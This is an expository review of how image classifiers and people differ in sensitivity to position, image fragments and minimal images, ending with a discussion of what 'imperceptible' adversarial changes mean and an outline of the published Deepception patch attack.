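All eight networks are convolutional, so they slide the same small filters across the whole image. A filter that responds to an ear should respond wherever the ear is, and if the picture shifts, the map of responses should shift with it. Networks such as ResNet-50 then average each map over all positions, which gives the same result if the map shifts. Azulay and Weiss prove that such a network gives exactly the same output for a shifted pattern if it computes a response at every position, ignoring what happens at the edges of the image.

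Real networks save computation by keeping only some of the responses, for example every second one, so their output can change when the image shifts. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) illustrates this with a row of eight values, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max-pooling, a common operation, takes the larger value in each pair and gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row first shifts by one place, the pairs change and the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. The average has doubled, although the pattern is the same. Signal engineers call this error aliasing, and it occurs when samples are too far apart to capture the detail in a signal.

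The standard remedy is to blur before discarding values. In Zhang's example, max-pooling at every position gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Blurring replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours (weights ¼, ½ and ¼). Keeping every second value then gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for one alignment and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the other. The individual values still differ, but both sets now average 0.75.

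With blurring, ResNet-50 gave the same answer to two differently shifted copies of an image 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points more often, depending on the filter. Accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, although blurring removes information.

Blurring helps only partly because networks also apply nonlinear steps. The most common one subtracts a constant and sets negative results to zero. Azulay and Weiss give an example in which a blurred spike, sampled at every second place, yields either 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0, depending on its alignment. Both add up to 8, but if the next step subtracts 5 and sets negative results to zero, the first becomes all zeros and the second keeps a 1 (the paper lists 6 because it uses 5 as a cut-off instead of subtracting it). When small pictures were placed on a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed the answers of networks with blurring about 15% of the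 time.

Subsampling also complicates comparisons between Ouarti and Carmona's 16 positions. VGG-16 and VGG-19 halve the resolution five times, so the alignment between picture and samples repeats only every 32 pixels. The columns of the grid start at pixels 0, 56, 112 and 168, which leave remainders of 0, 24, 16 and 8 when divided by 32. Moving a patch from one column to another therefore changes its alignment as well as its location. Steps of 32 or 64 pixels would have kept the alignment constant.

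The edges of the image also provide position information. A filter at the edge extends beyond the picture, and designers usually fill the missing area with zeros (zero-padding). Responses near the edge therefore differ from those in the middle, and later layers carry the difference inwards. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) found that zero-padding leads networks to encode absolute position, which networks without padding do not do. An earlier paper, *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020), trained a small network to read position from the responses of VGG-16. The small network performed much worse when VGG-16 had no zero-padding.

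Fully connected layers make position matter more directly. In the VGG networks, the last convolutional stage produces a coarse grid of responses, and the next layer has a separate weight for every cell of that grid. An ear in the top left corner therefore passes through different weights from the same ear in the centre, and training doesn't necessarily make those weights equal. The proof by Azulay and Weiss doesn't apply to these networks, because it requires an average over positions. Fully connected layers can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet-152 has the averaging step and still had the highest ratio in Ouarti and Carmona's table.

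Networks are usually trained on random crops of each photograph, but Azulay and Weiss found that this teaches them to ignore position only for images like those in the training set. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, and almost all the ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers show a close-up of the dog's face in the middle. Azulay and Weiss measured how similar each test image was to its ten nearest training images. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the network's answer for the most similar images, but it changed the answer nearly 30% of the time for the least similar ones.

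### Position effects in newer networks

Many newer networks are vision transformers, which cut the image into a grid of squares, often 16 pixels wide, and combine information from all of them. Standard versions add a code for each square's location, without which the network could not tell how the squares were arranged. Shifting the image by anything other than a whole number of squares changes the contents of every square, and a larger shift also pairs the contents with different location codes.

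Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested both convolutional networks and transformers by moving an ordinary crop, so that one edge of the scene disappeared and a new strip appeared on the other side. Among their networks were ConvNeXt-L, a more recent convolutional design, and two transformers trained on very large image collections, OpenCLIP and DINOv2. The table gives the share of images on which each network's answer stayed the same:

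| Network | Random 1-pixel shift | Worst 1-pixel shift | Worst shift of up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5% | 86.5% | 69.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.9% | 94.4% | 85.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 94.4% | 85.4% | 65.3% |
| DINOv2 | 97.6% | 93.5% | 84.2% |

The worst shift is much more damaging than a random one because the experimenter tries every permitted shift and counts the image as a failure if any changes the answer. Very large training sets have not solved the problem, since OpenCLIP is no more stable than ResNet-50.

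More recent measurements show that a transformer's design can make a large difference to how consistently it classifies shifted images. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, studied XCiT, a transformer that includes some convolutional layers. They shifted images by random amounts, with pixels that left one side reappearing on the other. A small version of XCiT gave the same answer after the shift on 91.4% of images, and a very small version did so on 83.7%. They then removed the location codes, blurred the signal wherever aliasing could arise, and used a form of attention (the step that combines information across the image) that treats shifted inputs consistently. Consistency rose to 99.5% and 99.2% respectively, with almost no change in accuracy, but training time for the small version increased from 69 to 487 hours.

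XCiT-Small was also compared with other transformers on more realistic shifts, and the networks' ranking depended on the kind of shift. A standard vision transformer's score fell the most when the crop moved by whole pixels, but it did better than the designs with convolutional layers when the crop moved by a fraction of a pixel.

All these experiments shift the whole image. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to Ouarti and Carmona's experiment, but has better controls. Chew, Huang and colleagues pasted small pictures of objects onto textured backgrounds, either in the central cell of a 7 by 7 grid or in its outer ring, and kept each object the same size in both positions. They tested versions of CLIP, a family of networks trained to match pictures with captions. With the smallest objects, the average accuracy of four such networks was 25.5% in the centre and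 22.1% in the outer ring.

That gap of about 3.5 points is modest next to ratios in the thousands, but the two measures are not directly comparable, because a score that is already negligible can fall a thousandfold without changing the network's answer. Chew and colleagues found much larger gaps in real photographs of two objects, up to 56 points for one network, though the objects' size and surroundings in those photographs varied along with their position.

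They attribute the bias to the networks' final stage, which gives too much weight to the centre when it combines information from the whole image. Changing that stage in four CLIP networks raised accuracy for off-centre objects in the real photographs by an average of 8.9 points, but the gap between centre and edge on the textured backgrounds stayed at about 3.4 points. The explanation may account for part of the difficulty with real scenes, but not for the effect of position alone.

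A network's sensitivity to position can depend on its training as well as its design. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) moved a segment of an image to different positions and found that the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier stayed fairly stable, while CLIP's version of ResNet-50 showed a clear bias. CLIP's version also replaces the final average over positions with a learned attention step, so the difference may not come from training alone. Among CLIP's transformers, those with smaller squares or higher resolution were less biased.

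Sensitivity to position can be useful. If the sky is almost always at the top of the training photographs, for example, a network that uses this will be more accurate on similar photographs. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) found that datasets differ in how much an object's position helps to identify it, and that the best way to encode position depends on the dataset.

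### Networks that only add up patches

In one family of networks, BagNets, the relation between patches and the final score is explicit. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built BagNets by modifying ResNet-50 so that each of its final responses depends on only a small square of the image. A BagNet computes logits for each square separately, averages them over the image, and then applies softmax, so the arrangement of the squares does not affect the score.

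BagNets are surprisingly accurate given how small their squares are. With squares 17 pixels wide, each covering 0.6% of a 224-by-224-pixel picture, the correct category was among the five highest-scoring ones for 80.5% of ImageNet pictures, about the same as for AlexNet. With squares 33 pixels wide, each covering 2.2%, the figure was 87.6%. The network combines evidence from all the squares in a picture.

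A simplified example shows how copies add up. Suppose a picture consists of four squares, each either blank or showing a cat's ear. A blank square gives every category a logit of 0, and an ear gives "cat" a logit of 4 and every other category 0. Each ear then adds 4/4 = 1 to the picture's average logit for "cat", wherever it is:

| Ears | Average logit for "cat" | Score with 2 categories | Score with 1,000 categories |
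|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.0027 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.0073 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.052 |

With 1,000 categories, each ear multiplies the score by about 2.7, and four ears score 19 times as high as one. Repeating a patch can therefore raise the score greatly without any interaction between the copies. Adding logits is enough to produce such gains when the scores are small, as they were in Ouarti and Carmona's experiments.

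The activation-inhibition property would be harder for a BagNet to reproduce. A second copy of a patch has the same effect on a BagNet's logit at any position, apart from differences caused by subsampling, the image's edges and squares that overlap both copies. If a copy raised a network's logit at one position and clearly lowered it at another, the network would have to be doing more than averaging patches.

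Brendel and Bethge ran a similar test of interaction on ordinary networks. They hid patches of a photograph one at a time and added up the resulting changes in the logit, then compared this sum with the change from hiding all the patches at once. For a BagNet, the two are equal if the patches are far enough apart. In VGG-16, they found few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more. But they measured the correlation between the two quantities, which can be perfect even if one is always twice the other.

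If VGG-16 mostly adds up local evidence, rearranging a picture should lower its accuracy only a little. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with a method that preserves local texture but destroys overall shape, and VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They say that people find such pictures much harder to recognize, but they give no measurements.

Adding evidence this way can also give a higher score to the wrong picture. Brendel and Bethge point out that five separate wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bicycle" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. Their BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by the angler's fingers, because the training photographs typically show someone holding the fish up as a trophy.

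A BagNet's accuracy shows that small parts are enough to classify most ImageNet pictures, but other networks may not use the same parts. To test whether they do, Brendel and Bethge hid the 100 squares, each 8 by 8 pixels, that a 17-pixel BagNet relied on most, covering about 13% of the picture. The average score of the leading category fell to 0.15 in VGG-16, but only to 0.37 in ResNet-152. Both networks depend on many of the same parts as the BagNet, but ResNet-152 can make more use of the rest of the picture.

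## Which parts of an image are enough for people and for networks?

Part of a picture can influence an observer's answer without being enough for the right answer by itself. Psychologists have separate methods for measuring influence and sufficiency, and researchers have applied both to networks. People and networks can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, and both tend to fail abruptly when the piece gets slightly smaller. But they usually need different pieces. An early study reported that only people fail abruptly because it tested networks on pieces selected for people.

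### Bubbles

Gosselin and Schyns (2001), in *Bubbles*, introduced a way to find the parts of a picture that help people answer correctly. On each trial, the observer sees the picture through a few soft-edged round apertures (the bubbles) at random positions, with the rest of the picture blank. Over many trials, every location is sometimes visible and sometimes hidden, and the experimenter can relate correct answers to what was visible. Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, give the calculation. If W is the visibility of a location on one trial, from 0 (hidden) to 1 (fully visible), the location's value is:

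B = (sum of W over correct trials) / (sum of W over all trials)

With hard-edged apertures, W is always 0 or 1, and B at each location is the proportion of correct answers on trials that showed that location. Suppose an observer judges whether faces are male or female. She is right on 90 of the 100 trials that showed the left eye and on 60 of the 100 that showed the chin. B is then 0.9 at the left eye and 0.6 at the chin, so the eye helps her more.

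Such a map applies to only one task. In *Show me the features! Understanding recognition from the use of visual information*, Schyns, Bonnar and Gosselin used the method on three judgements about faces: who the person is, whether the face is male or female, and whether it has an expression.

The number of apertures determines how hard the task is. In an experiment on rats, researchers chose the number for each rat that lowered its accuracy by 10% compared with whole objects. *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* then ran a closely matched test on classifiers built on VGG-16, with 40 apertures on a black background. Direct comparisons between networks and people seem to be rarer.

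The apertures can distort the map by changing how people do the task. Someone who normally identifies a face by the eyes alone may turn to the mouth when only the mouth is visible, and the map will then include both. Gosselin and Schyns checked their results by showing people whole faces, only the helpful regions, or only the unhelpful ones. People did about as well with the helpful regions as with whole faces, and much worse with the unhelpful ones. But all the images had the same total contrast, so the helpful regions had more contrast on their own than as part of a whole face, as Murray and Gold point out. People who need only one of several helpful features would also do about equally well with whole faces and with the helpful regions alone.

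Murray and Gold's experiment used four discs, each with a notch cut out. When the notches face inwards, people see the edges of a square that isn't there, and three observers judged whether this square was slightly fat or thin. In an earlier experiment that left the whole picture visible, people had judged the shape by one or two complete vertical sides, including the empty stretch between the discs. Murray and Gold expected that showing the picture through small apertures would weaken the illusion, and they conclude that the apertures drastically changed the observers' strategies. Showing networks fragments on a black background may similarly change how they classify images.

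### Classification images

The earlier experiment with the discs used a classification image, which relies on noise instead of apertures. On every trial, the experimenter adds random brightness changes to the whole picture, and by chance some of them push the observer towards one answer. The average noise for each answer shows which changes had that effect. If there are two pictures, X and Y, and N_XY is the average noise on trials when the experimenter showed X and the observer answered "Y", the classification image is:

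C = (N_XX + N_YX) − (N_XY + N_YY)

The first bracket covers trials where the observer answered "X" and the second covers trials where she answered "Y", so C is positive wherever extra brightness makes the answer "X" more likely.

Consider a picture of four pixels in which the noise makes each pixel either brighter (+1) or darker (−1). To keep the example short, there is only noise and no underlying picture. The observer adds the first two values, subtracts the third, ignores the fourth, and answers "X" if the total is above zero. Over the 16 possible noise patterns, the averages are:

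| Answer | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "X" | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| "Y" | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The difference matches the observer's weights, although the experimenter knows only the noise and the observer's answers. More generally, Murray and Gold consider any observer who computes a weighted sum of the pixels, adds internal noise and compares the total with a criterion. If the noise in the picture is normally distributed, C is on average proportional to that observer's weights.

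For an unbiased observer of this kind, Bubbles measures the weight at each location multiplied by the difference between X and Y there, blurred twice by the shape of the aperture. If X and Y were identical at the second pixel, Bubbles would not reveal that pixel's influence on the observer's answers. Classification images are therefore better for finding irrelevant details that an observer relies on.

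A deep network does more than compute a weighted sum, so a classification image can only approximate what it computes. To measure how good the approximation is, Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, fed a million noise images to a small convolutional network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy, then averaged the images that received each answer. The averages for 0 to 7 looked like the digits. But when they classified real digits by choosing the best-matching average, they got only 25.8% right, compared with 10% for guessing.

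Borji and Lin did the same with logistic regression, a simple model that does compute weighted sums. Its averages did not look like digits, but they classified 47.6% of real digits correctly. A classification image that looks like a digit can therefore capture less about the classes than one that does not. Borji and Lin suggest that convolutional networks may share mechanisms with human vision because the networks' averages look like digits. But they tested no people, and the logistic regression result is a reason not to judge the averages by appearance.

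The method did much worse on ImageNet. The averages from ResNet-152 classified 0.18% of photographs correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The network assigned none of the million noise images to 564 of the 1,000 categories. The noise images were 32 pixels wide, while the network had trained on images 224 pixels wide, so a larger experiment might do better.

### The same noisy faces for people and networks

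Song, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, obtained classification images from people and networks. They added noise to a face midway between the average man and the average woman. The noise was made of 4,092 wave patterns with frequencies from 2 to 32 cycles per image. Sixteen people each judged whether 1,000 noisy faces were male or female. VGG-Face, a network trained first to identify individuals and then to tell men from women, judged 20,000 such faces.

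The two classification images had a correlation of 0.73. They agreed mostly in the broad patterns of light and shade, with correlations of 0.87 at 2 cycles per image and 0.76 at 4, but only 0.25, 0.19 and 0.11 at 8, 16 and 32. People and VGG-Face may use different fine details, but the human classification image may be too noisy to tell. Only 12 of the 4,092 waves had a statistically significant effect on people's answers, compared with 104 for VGG-Face.

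Song and colleagues also retrained AlexNet, which had learned to classify objects, on the same task. Its classification image had a correlation of −0.04 with the human one, although the network was right on 89.3% of ordinary test faces, compared with 98.6% for VGG-Face. VGG-16 has the same design as VGG-Face but, like AlexNet, had learned to classify objects. Its result was also very different from people's, so the design alone does not explain why VGG-Face's result was similar to theirs. Song and colleagues attribute the similarity to experience in identifying individuals. But VGG-Face had also trained on more than two million face pictures, and the experiment does not separate the effect of identifying faces from the effect of seeing so many of them.

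Another of their tests casts doubt on AlexNet's result. Song and colleagues used each classification image as a template to sort 26,902 photographs of faces. They measured the distance between the average scores of female and male faces in standard deviations, much like d':

| Template | Separation of female and male faces |
|---|---|
| From VGG-Face | 1.62 |
| From people | 1.58 |
| Randomised image | 0.30 |
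| From AlexNet | −0.35 |

AlexNet's template classified the faces slightly worse than chance. AlexNet itself is right on 89.3% of faces, so it can't be relying mainly on that template. The classification image probably failed to capture how AlexNet judges ordinary faces, so the correlation of −0.04 is weak evidence that AlexNet and people use different parts of a face.

### Minimal images

To find out which pieces of an image are enough for recognition, experimenters can show people one piece at a time and make it smaller until they no longer recognise it. Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, started with a picture of an object. If at least half of the observers recognised it, the researchers made slightly smaller versions by cropping it by 20% or lowering its resolution by 20%, and tested each version on other people. They repeated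 this until they reached what they called a minimal image, a piece that at least half of the observers recognised but whose smaller versions were each recognised by fewer than half.

Ullman and colleagues showed each participant only one piece of any picture, because someone who has recognised a large piece may recognise a smaller one from memory. They therefore needed about 14,000 participants, whom they recruited online.

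People's recognition rate fell by an average of 71 percentage points between a minimal image and a slightly smaller version of it. For computer models of the time, the rate fell by only 14 points on the same pieces, with a standard deviation of 24. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that are critical for recognition and that the models lacked.

Their definition requires human recognition to fall from at least 50% to below 50%. A drop from 51% to 49% would qualify, so the size of the 71-point drop is a finding about people, not a result of the definition. The definition doesn't require the models' recognition to fall at all, because Ullman and colleagues chose the pieces using people's answers, and a model's recognition could fail at a different point.

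### Regions where a tiny change flips the answer

Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, searched for those breaking points in 500 ImageNet photographs. They gave VGG-16, Inception and ResNet every possible square region of a given size, resized to fit the network's input, and recorded whether the correct category was among the network's top five. They then compared each region with the regions produced by shifting it one pixel or shortening its sides by two pixels. The search took about five minutes per photograph on eight graphics processors, and would be far too slow with people.

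An image region is called a fragile recognition image if shifting or shrinking it changes a network's answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The loose definition requires at least one of the possible shifts or reductions to do this, and the strict definition requires all of them to. The closest equivalent of a human minimal image is a strict fragile region that the network recognizes correctly but gets wrong once the region is shrunk.

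Fragile regions were common, especially among small regions. ResNet was the most affected of the three networks:

| Side of the region, relative to the picture's shorter side | Definition | Fragile regions in ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | loose, shrinking | almost 1 in 50 |
| 20% | loose, shrinking | almost 2 in 25 |
| 20% | strict, shrinking | 1 in 250 |

According to the paper, fragile regions are eight times more frequent at the smaller size, but the fractions it reports imply about four times. In a square image, each larger region covers 64% of the area and each smaller one covers 4%.

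Srivastava and colleagues then tested whether the same small reductions in a region also impair people's recognition. They randomly picked 40 pairs, each with a region that a network got right and a slightly smaller version that it got wrong. Separate groups of 20 people saw the two versions and chose among ten broad categories such as dog, boat or furniture. People's success rates on the two versions differed by 14.5 percentage points on average, while the networks' confidence differed by 56 points.

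People may be even less affected than the 14.5-point average suggests. The paper does not specify whether positive and negative differences cancel out in this average. If they don't, much of it could be chance. When 70% of people recognise an image, two groups of 20 who see the same image will differ by about 12 points on average. The 56-point figure is also biased upward, because Srivastava and colleagues chose pairs on which the network's answer flipped.

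They also compared the two kinds of minimal image on six of Ullman and colleagues' pictures, using regions of the same size. Each picture had on average 13.4 minimal images for networks and 5.3 for people. The human minimal images centred on meaningful parts, such as an eagle's head and wing, while the network ones contained mostly background. In every picture, less than 6% of all marked locations appeared on both the human and network maps.

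The difference in location is consistent with the results from the 40 pairs. The counts are harder to compare, because the human search followed a branching series of 20% reductions, whereas the network search tried every position in steps of one or two pixels. The human search could have missed minimal images that an exhaustive search would find, which would lower both the human count and the overlap.

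### Is it only sensitivity to position?

Networks often change their answer when an object moves by a pixel, even across a black background, where the object's own pixels stay the same. Shifting the visible region of an image by a pixel is a similar change, but it also removes a row or column of the picture on one side and adds a new one on the other. Shrinking the region removes part of the picture too.

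Srivastava and colleagues separated the two effects with a small convolutional network and CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel-wide photographs in ten categories. The network's second pooling layer takes the largest response within an area, which they enlarged from three pixels to the whole image. They also kept the convolutional responses at every position, so that the object's location should no longer matter except near the edges.

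The larger pooling area mostly solved the position problem for pictures 12 pixels wide on a black background. The share of one-pixel moves that changed the network's answer fell from 75% to 10%, and most of the remaining changes occurred near the edges. But when the network saw 12-pixel regions cut from the photographs, the larger pooling area reduced the number of fragile regions by only about 10%, and about 65% of regions were still fragile.

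The difference could have arisen because the network received the cut-out regions enlarged to fill its input, while the moving pictures kept their size on a black background. Srivastava and colleagues so repeated the test with the regions on a blank background, and reached the same conclusion. Most of the fragility in this network must come from the small change in what is visible. The network is small and was trained on tiny pictures, so the proportions could differ in larger networks.

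Adding small crops to the training set also reduced the number of fragile regions, as did standard methods against overfitting, but many remained. Shifman and Weiss moved ordinary crops by one pixel and found that newer networks are still sensitive to such shifts.

### Choosing the pieces for the machine

Ullman and colleagues tested models on pieces chosen for people, and Srivastava and colleagues tested people on pieces chosen for networks. In both cases, the observer the pieces were chosen for showed the larger drop. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) asked what would happen if they searched for a network's own minimal images, much as had been done for people, and then tested the network on them.

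The study used BagNet-33, a network that adds up evidence from squares 33 pixels wide. A program started with a whole picture, cropped it or lowered its resolution, kept the version with the highest score for the right category, and repeated the process until every smaller version scored below 0.5. On the pictures from Ullman and colleagues' experiment, the score fell by 0.99 on average from the last recognisable piece to the best of its smaller versions. The drop was also large on a set of ImageNet photographs.

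Funke and colleagues calculated the drop more strictly than Ullman and colleagues had for people, comparing each minimal image with its best smaller version instead of its worst.

BagNet-33's drop of 0.99 is a difference between class scores, which can jump from almost 1 to almost 0 if the logits are large. The human drop of 0.71 is a difference between shares of people, and the average drop is less steep when people fail at different sizes. The larger number therefore doesn't mean that BagNet-33 fails more abruptly than people do. But the result shows that an abrupt drop is not unique to human vision, and that the models' small drop in 2016 depended on whose minimal images they were tested on.

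Funke and colleagues also disagree that the models lacked something critical for recognition. People do poorly on image pieces chosen for a network, which by the same reasoning would mean that human vision lacks something critical too. Funke and colleagues conclude that people and the network are both sensitive to small losses of information and differ only in their precise minimal features.

Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, reached a similar result with a network that classifies a picture by its most informative patch. They trained a separate version for each of 16 patch sizes, on grayscale pictures 32 pixels wide. The network's confidence fell by 0.64 on average between one of its own minimal patches and the best slightly smaller patch inside it. It fell by only 0.11 on the minimal images for human viewers from two of Ullman and colleagues' pictures.

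Fonaryov and Lindenbaum think the number of possible answers explains part of this difference. People had to name the object without a list, while the network chose among ten categories. A patch that is not enough to identify an aeroplane among all possible objects may still be enough to distinguish it from a frog or a tree. As this explanation predicts, people found most of the network's minimal patches hard to recognise.

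They found an average of 51.5 minimal patches per picture, but only 20.6 after leaving out patches that were shifted by one pixel from another, which is close to the 15.1 that Ullman and colleagues found for people. The higher count for networks in Srivastava and colleagues' comparison may also include many near-duplicates.

### Being enough and being used

Part of an image can be enough for recognition without being the part an observer normally relies on. Funke and colleagues show this with line drawings in which one long contour, surrounded by shorter lines, is either closed or open. People correctly judged which it was 88.4% of the time, and a retrained ResNet-50 did so 99.95% of the time. BagNet-33, which can't follow a contour all the way round, still reached almost 90%, so high accuracy on this task doesn't show that an observer follows the whole contour. BagNet-33 often recognised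 an open contour by a loose end on a short segment, because all the surrounding lines in the training drawings had longer segments.

ResNet-50 seems to use something else, because it still did well when some of the surrounding lines also had short segments, while BagNet-33 failed. But ResNet-50 fell to about chance when the line width changed, so it probably wasn't following the contour as a person would either.

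Small pieces can be enough for networks to recognise even drawings with little texture. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* tested networks that differed in how large an area each feature could cover. For a collection of sketches, areas larger than 47 by 47 pixels, about 4% to 5% of the image, improved recognition only slightly. The paper then searched for the smallest pieces each network could still recognise.

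### Minimal video clips

*What can human minimal videos tell us about dynamic recognition models?* (2021) extended the search to video. In it, 30 people described the object and action in each reduced clip. They recognised 94% of the original clips, which averaged 175 frames, and 71% of the minimal clips, which had two small frames. Any further reduction clearly lowered recognition.

Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations*, compared more than 3,000 people with Side4Video, a 2023 video model. They cropped 36 short first-person clips of kitchen tasks, such as pouring or cutting, until people could no longer recognise the action. People's recognition again dropped sharply just below the minimal size, while the model's declined more gradually.

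Funke and colleagues' objection applies here too, because the crops were minimal for people. The model's performance could decline gradually on these crops but abruptly on crops selected for the model. The clips were also chosen using another action-recognition network. It had classified half of them with more than 60% confidence, and its top five answers for the other half did not include the right action.

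People relied on a few important details, especially hands touching objects, whereas Side4Video often relied on the surroundings and on simpler visual features. Its confidence sometimes rose when cropping removed part of the scene. People could cope with scrambled frames as long as the important details remained visible. The model was often insensitive to frame order, although this varied with the action.

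Side4Video is a specialised model, so these results may not apply to the general-purpose models of 2026. A fairer comparison would give people and models the same list of possible actions, let each model search for its own minimal clips, and then test people and models on both the human and the model clips.

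## What is being claimed when an adversarial change is called imperceptible?

People and networks often rely on different parts of a picture, so an attacker can change what matters to the network without changing people's answers about the picture. Papers on such attacks usually call the change imperceptible, which can mean at least five different things, and evidence for one meaning is often no evidence for the others. Many influential papers showed only that the change was small in pixel terms. One early paper did include an experiment with people, but the experiment tested a weaker claim than the paper made.

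### Five claims

An author who calls a change imperceptible may mean that:

- the change is within a pixel-norm budget, such as 8/255
- people cannot see the change even with the original beside it
- people who see only the altered image cannot tell that anyone altered it
- people notice something but cannot tell what it is
- people notice the change but still name the object correctly

All but the first are claims about people. The strongest is that people see no difference between the altered image and the original when the two are side by side. If that is true, they will also name the object as before and have no more reason to suspect the altered image than the original. The reverse doesn't hold, since people can name an object correctly in a picture that is obviously damaged.

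Suppose an attacker edits a photograph of a cat in front of a blue wall, turning the wall green, and a network then classifies the cat as a lynx. The change far exceeds any usual limit on perturbation size, and anyone who sees both photographs will notice it and can describe it. But because walls come in many colours, someone who sees only the green version has no reason to suspect an edit and will still call the animal a cat.

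*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) describes existing attacks that recolour only regions that look natural in many colours. It lists two separate requirements for such an attack. People must give the altered image the same label as the original, and they must not perceive it as modified when they see it on its own.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) measured how often people preferred an altered image, where 50% would mean no preference. With large changes, people preferred recoloured images 43.7% of the time and retextured ones 40.6%. For ordinary pixel noise, the figure fell from 49.7% to 33.2% when the noise became comparably large. The figure can be near 50% even when the change is visible, because a person may see clearly that two walls differ in colour and have no idea which photograph is the original.

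Keeping a change within a budget does not guarantee that any of the claims about people is true. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged photographs of birds one at a time and said whether each was altered. They did poorly with the smallest changes, but they identified most of the altered images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. Each participant saw ten photographs in five versions, one of them unaltered, so they may have detected some changes by remembering the original.

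A change within the budget can even make people name the object differently. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) altered handwritten digits so that people read a different digit while a network's answer stayed the same. Adversarially trained networks agreed with people on these images less often than other networks did. A follow-up, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), traces the problem to the assumption that every change within the budget preserves the correct label. If it doesn't, a network that learns to ignore all such changes will also ignore some it should respond to.

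Changes that exceed the budget can also be hard to see. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of slightly shifting or rotating the whole picture, which people barely notice even though it changes many pixel values.

### Matching the claim to the threat

An attacker rarely needs all five claims to be true. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked what real attackers would need and found that it depends on who is looking:

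| Attack | Who is looking | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter | Viewers who want the stream to work | Viewers can still follow the match |
| Getting a banned person past face-recognition cameras | Guards who don't know every banned face | The disguise looks like an ordinary face |
| Giving a voice assistant a hidden command | Bystanders | Bystanders don't recognise the sound as a command |
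| Unlocking a stolen phone with a fake face | Nobody | No limit on appearance |

In the boxing match example, the only claim needed is that people still recognise the content, and pirates already make visible changes such as cropping the picture or filming a television screen. The disguise has to look normal to the guards, who have no original to compare it with. The voice command can succeed even if people hear a noise, as long as they can't tell what it is, which makes it the audio equivalent of a visible patch that nobody can identify.

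Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling case in which the changed image had to be indistinguishable from the original. A subtler change may be easier to deny or give the attacker more time before anyone notices, but an attacker who can't manage one can still use a more visible change. An inspector with the original file could use a program to compare the two files and find a difference of a single pixel, so she would not need to rely on her eyes.

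Many papers use the example of road signs, which has a similar weakness. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, and neither requires any knowledge of deep networks.

Whether people can see the change when the two images are side by side matters more for the scientific argument that networks process images differently from people. If two images look identical to a person but a network labels them differently, the network must be responding to something the person can't see. But whether they look identical always depends on the observer, and Gilmer and colleagues point out that it varies with how much time people have and how motivated they are to look for differences. *SoK* (2024) builds on their categories and includes the observer in its formal definition of indistinguishability.

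### Deepception

Ouarti and Carmona used the four properties they had found in image patches to design an attack, which they called Deepception. It hides faint patches from one category in a picture of another. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Choose a patch that the network scores highly for its own category. Ouarti and Carmona used part of a mountain bike.
2. Fade the patch and blend it into the weakest colour channel of the picture under attack.
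3. Divide the picture into a grid, try the patch in different squares, and keep the position that most lowers the score of the picture's original category.
4. Add more copies in the same way until another category scores higher.

The attack needs the network's scores but not its weights. (The paper prints the stopping rule the wrong way round, as the original category scoring higher than the others, which is normally true before the attack begins.)

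Ouarti and Carmona tried five levels of transparency and found that fainter patches fooled the network less often. They chose a level that fooled it on 30% of images with a 4 by 4 grid. Inserting more patches raised the success rate. Two kinds of random noise were less effective than the patches, so the attack doesn't work merely by adding contrast.

In the final comparison, Deepception made VGG-19 misclassify 88% of 100 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. A universal adversarial perturbation, a single noise pattern that makes a network misclassify most images, did so for 75%. With only 100 images, the 95% intervals are about 80% to 93% for Deepception and 66% to 82% for the universal perturbation. If the two results came from separate samples, the 95% interval for the 13-point difference would be about 2 to 24 points. Deepception probably did better on this test, but its advantage could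 be small.

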